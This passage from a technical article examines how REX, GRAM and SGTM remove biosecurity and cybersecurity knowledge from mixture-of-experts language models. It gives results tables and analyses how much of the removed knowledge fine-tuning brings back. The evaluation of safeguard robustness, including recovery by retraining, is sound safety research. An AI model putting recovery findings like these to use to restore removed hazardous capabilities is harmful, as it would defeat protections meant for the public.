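Roland and colleagues also tested whether models could recover the removed knowledge by training them on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering, while a model treated with an unlearning method after training recovered almost fully. Across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal set larger models back further relative to ordinary models of the same size. Even so, larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company had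 not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models or tested it at frontier scale.

### How REX changes a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require training from scratch. In a finished model, masking new updates doesn't remove the knowledge that existing experts already hold. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, designed REX to weaken that knowledge in the original experts while preserving it in new ones. Their target data are the biosecurity and cybersecurity texts from WMDP's forget sets, and their general data are educational web pages.

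They begin by adding eight target experts to each layer, copied from existing ones. To choose which to copy, they take the percentage of target tokens for which the router selects each expert, subtract the percentage for general tokens, and favor the experts with the largest difference. An expert selected for 20% of target tokens and 18% of general tokens scores 2 points, so it is a worse candidate than one selected for 9% and 1%, which scores 8. They keep the original of each copied expert but scale it down by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7 so that it competes less with the copy.

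In a further training stage, the target experts train only on target tokens and the original experts only on general tokens. The router trains on both, while attention and the shared experts stay frozen. On general text, an activation mask also excludes the target experts before top-k routing, so the original experts must process that text without them.

Two routing losses push the router in the same direction. The mass loss uses z, the average share of routing weight that goes to the target experts. With the settings for Qwen3.5, it is

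L_mass = 6 · max(0, 0.75 − z) on target text

L_mass = max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

If the target experts receive 45% of the weight on target text, the loss is 6 × (0.75 − 0.45) = 1.8. The loss is zero once their share reaches 75%.

A low share on general text does not keep the target experts out of the top k, since the router could still select one with a small weight. The rank loss addresses this. If b is the kth-highest score among the original experts and h is the highest score among the target experts, then for each general token

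L_rank = max(0, 0.1 − (b − h))

If b is 2.0 and h is 2.3, the target expert would be selected, and the loss is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The loss falls to zero when h drops to 1.9, which keeps the target expert just outside the selection. This matters because the mask on general text applies only during this training stage, and afterwards the router scores every expert.

Jin and colleagues then remove the target experts and apply RMU to the remaining model. In most settings, this cleanup changes the routed and shared experts in three early layers. The target experts can later be added back to the cleaned model to give authorized users a full version.

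The paper's term for this process, "relocation", is only partly accurate. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biosecurity on Qwen3.5, the learning rate for the target experts was zero, so they remained copies of the originals with a little added noise. Any separation came from weakening and retraining the originals and from changing the router.

### Results in three models

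The researchers tested REX on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The first two have 256 routed experts per layer and the third has 128, and all three select eight per token. The table gives accuracy in percent after the cleanup, first with the target experts attached and then with them removed. WMDP scores are for the subject being removed.

| Model and subject | Original, WMDP | Attached, WMDP | Excised, WMDP | Attached, MMLU | Excised, MMLU |
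|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biosecurity | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 72.5 | 71.9 |

Excision brought every WMDP score within 9 points of the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU scores fell by at most 3.9 points. Other abilities usually changed little too. The one clear exception was Gemma's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems, which fell from 71.4% originally to 63.1% in the full cybersecurity version and 53.6% after excision. Later fine-tuning recovered most of the loss.

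At this stage, REX did about as well as the best of nine unlearning methods. Among methods that had not badly damaged the model, it had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six settings.

Jin and colleagues take the 48-point difference on Qwen3.5 as evidence that the target experts store the biosecurity knowledge. But the cleanup trained the remaining experts to scramble hidden states on hazardous text, and reattaching the target experts lets that text bypass many of the altered ones. Part of the difference may therefore come from restoring access to knowledge that remained in the rest of the model.

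### How much is removal and how much is cleanup

Excising the target experts before the cleanup shows their contribution more clearly. On Qwen3.5, this lowered the biosecurity score by 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. The cleanup then removed another 30.5 points, so the remaining weights could still supply most of the knowledge after excision alone. Reattaching the target experts to the cleaned model reversed both losses, which is consistent with the idea that they also let the model bypass the weights that the cleanup changed. Reattaching them only in the layers with changed weights would test this directly.

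The researchers also applied the same cleanup to the original models, without adding or deleting any experts. The table compares the WMDP scores.

| Model and subject | Original | Excision only | Cleanup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4, biosecurity | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 |
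| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 30.9 | 29.4 |

Cleanup alone achieved 67% to 93% of the total reduction, and relocation with excision achieved 13% to 49%. The shares don't add up to 100% because the effects overlap. RMU caused much more of the immediate drop in WMDP scores than deleting experts did, especially on Gemma, where excision alone barely affected cybersecurity scores.

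A control on Intern-S2 shows that the choice of experts still matters. Before the cleanup, removing the target experts lowered the biosecurity score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing eight random original experts from each layer lowered it only to 78.9%, averaged over five random selections. MMLU was about the same in both cases, at 82.3% and 82.4%.

Removing random experts is a useful control but not a very strict one. In the biosecurity settings, the target experts receive 65–76% of the routing weight on target text, whereas eight random experts out of more than 256 would normally receive very little. As with the deletions in DeepSeek-R1, a stricter control would remove other experts that receive as much routing weight on the target text.

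Jin and colleagues also tested the parts of the training stage on Intern-S2. The first column shows how much biosecurity knowledge remained after excision but before the cleanup, and the second shows how many points excision removed.

| Training | WMDP after excision | Removed by excision |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.3 | 15.1 |
| Without the activation mask | 65.9 | 14.8 |
| Without the routing losses | 70.2 | 13.8 |
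| Gradient mask only | 68.4 | 15.8 |

The full method left the least knowledge in the model after the target experts were removed, but removing them took out slightly more knowledge when the model was trained with the gradient mask alone. Adding the activation mask and the routing losses lowered the score from 84.2% to 79.4% before the target experts were removed. These additions therefore seem to help by making the whole model forget more rather than by gathering more knowledge in the removable experts. The differences are small, and each variant was trained only once.

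### Losses in neighbouring subjects

In the biosecurity versions, accuracy fell by about 20 points on ten biology and health subjects in MMLU. The overall score doesn't show that the loss is concentrated there, because those subjects make up only 15% of the questions.

| Model | Biology and health, original | After removal | After fine-tuning | Other subjects, original | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
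| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 |

On Qwen3.5, this is about a third of the model's advantage over guessing in those subjects. Removing cybersecurity knowledge similarly lowered accuracy in computer science by 15 to 23 points. REX therefore preserves accuracy much better in distant subjects than in close ones, but separability requires preserving it in both.

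Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on biology and health after cleanup alone, but 68.2% after both cleanup and excision. Jin and colleagues infer that cleanup only suppresses answers to the hazardous questions, while excision removes the knowledge around them. They may be right, but the gap would look the same if relocation had damaged more biology knowledge than necessary.

Some loss may be unavoidable, because medicine and hazardous virology both require knowing how viruses work. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studies this with six models that used SGTM for between 0% and 100% of their training steps, which varied how closely biology was tied to other knowledge. It concludes that closer ties make unlearning do more damage to other knowledge. This suggests that separating subjects early would help, but a developer can't do that with a finished model.

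### What fine-tuning brings back

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data. With REX, the biosecurity score on Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the separately tuned RMU baseline, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, nearly back to the original score. REX still had the lowest WMDP score in all six settings, although its lead on Gemma's cybersecurity questions was only 1.5 points. Its biosecurity score rose much more on Intern-S2, from 29.6% to 55.0%.

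These REX results depend on the order of the steps. The researchers reattached the target experts, fine-tuned the full model and then excised the experts again. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. For that person, the relevant figure is from the control, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model after excision. The table gives WMDP scores after fine-tuning.

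| Model and subject | Original | Cleanup only | Excised, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then excised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | 84.0 | 78.8 | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | 84.5 | 81.0 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, biosecurity | 78.8 | 71.5 | 55.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 55.3 | 43.5 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 59.1 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 51.1 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 34.0 |

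Fine-tuning the excised Qwen3.5 raised its biosecurity score to 63.0%, almost the same as the 62.9% it had before the cleanup. Intern-S2 reached 64.6%, compared with 64.3% before the cleanup. In these two cases, ordinary fine-tuning apparently reversed the cleanup but not the excision. The excised models still scored about 20 points below the fine-tuned originals, which is the best evidence that REX's excision is durable. Fine-tuning reversed less of the cleanup on Gemma and in the cybersecurity settings.

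The researchers attribute the better results in the last column to routing. While the target experts are attached, fine-tuning on text related to the target changes mainly those experts, so removing them also removes the changes. The detour may also help, because if such text mostly bypasses the scrambled experts, fine-tuning is less likely to repair them, and the cleanup is still in place when the target experts are removed. Under either explanation, the protection might weaken if a user fine-tuned the delivered model again, which the researchers did not test.

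It also didn't test fine-tuning on the target domain. The instruction data excluded its life-science subsets, so even the rebound to 63.0% came without deliberate training on biology. Someone trying to recover hazardous knowledge would use relevant text, as Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues did in their recovery tests. Those teams could also compare their results with models pretrained on filtered data, but no version of Qwen3.5 pretrained without biosecurity text is available. To make a similar comparison, researchers could pretrain a smaller mixture-of-experts model twice, with and without the target text. They could then apply REX to the model trained with the text, fine-tune both on the same biosecurity data and compare how quickly they learn.
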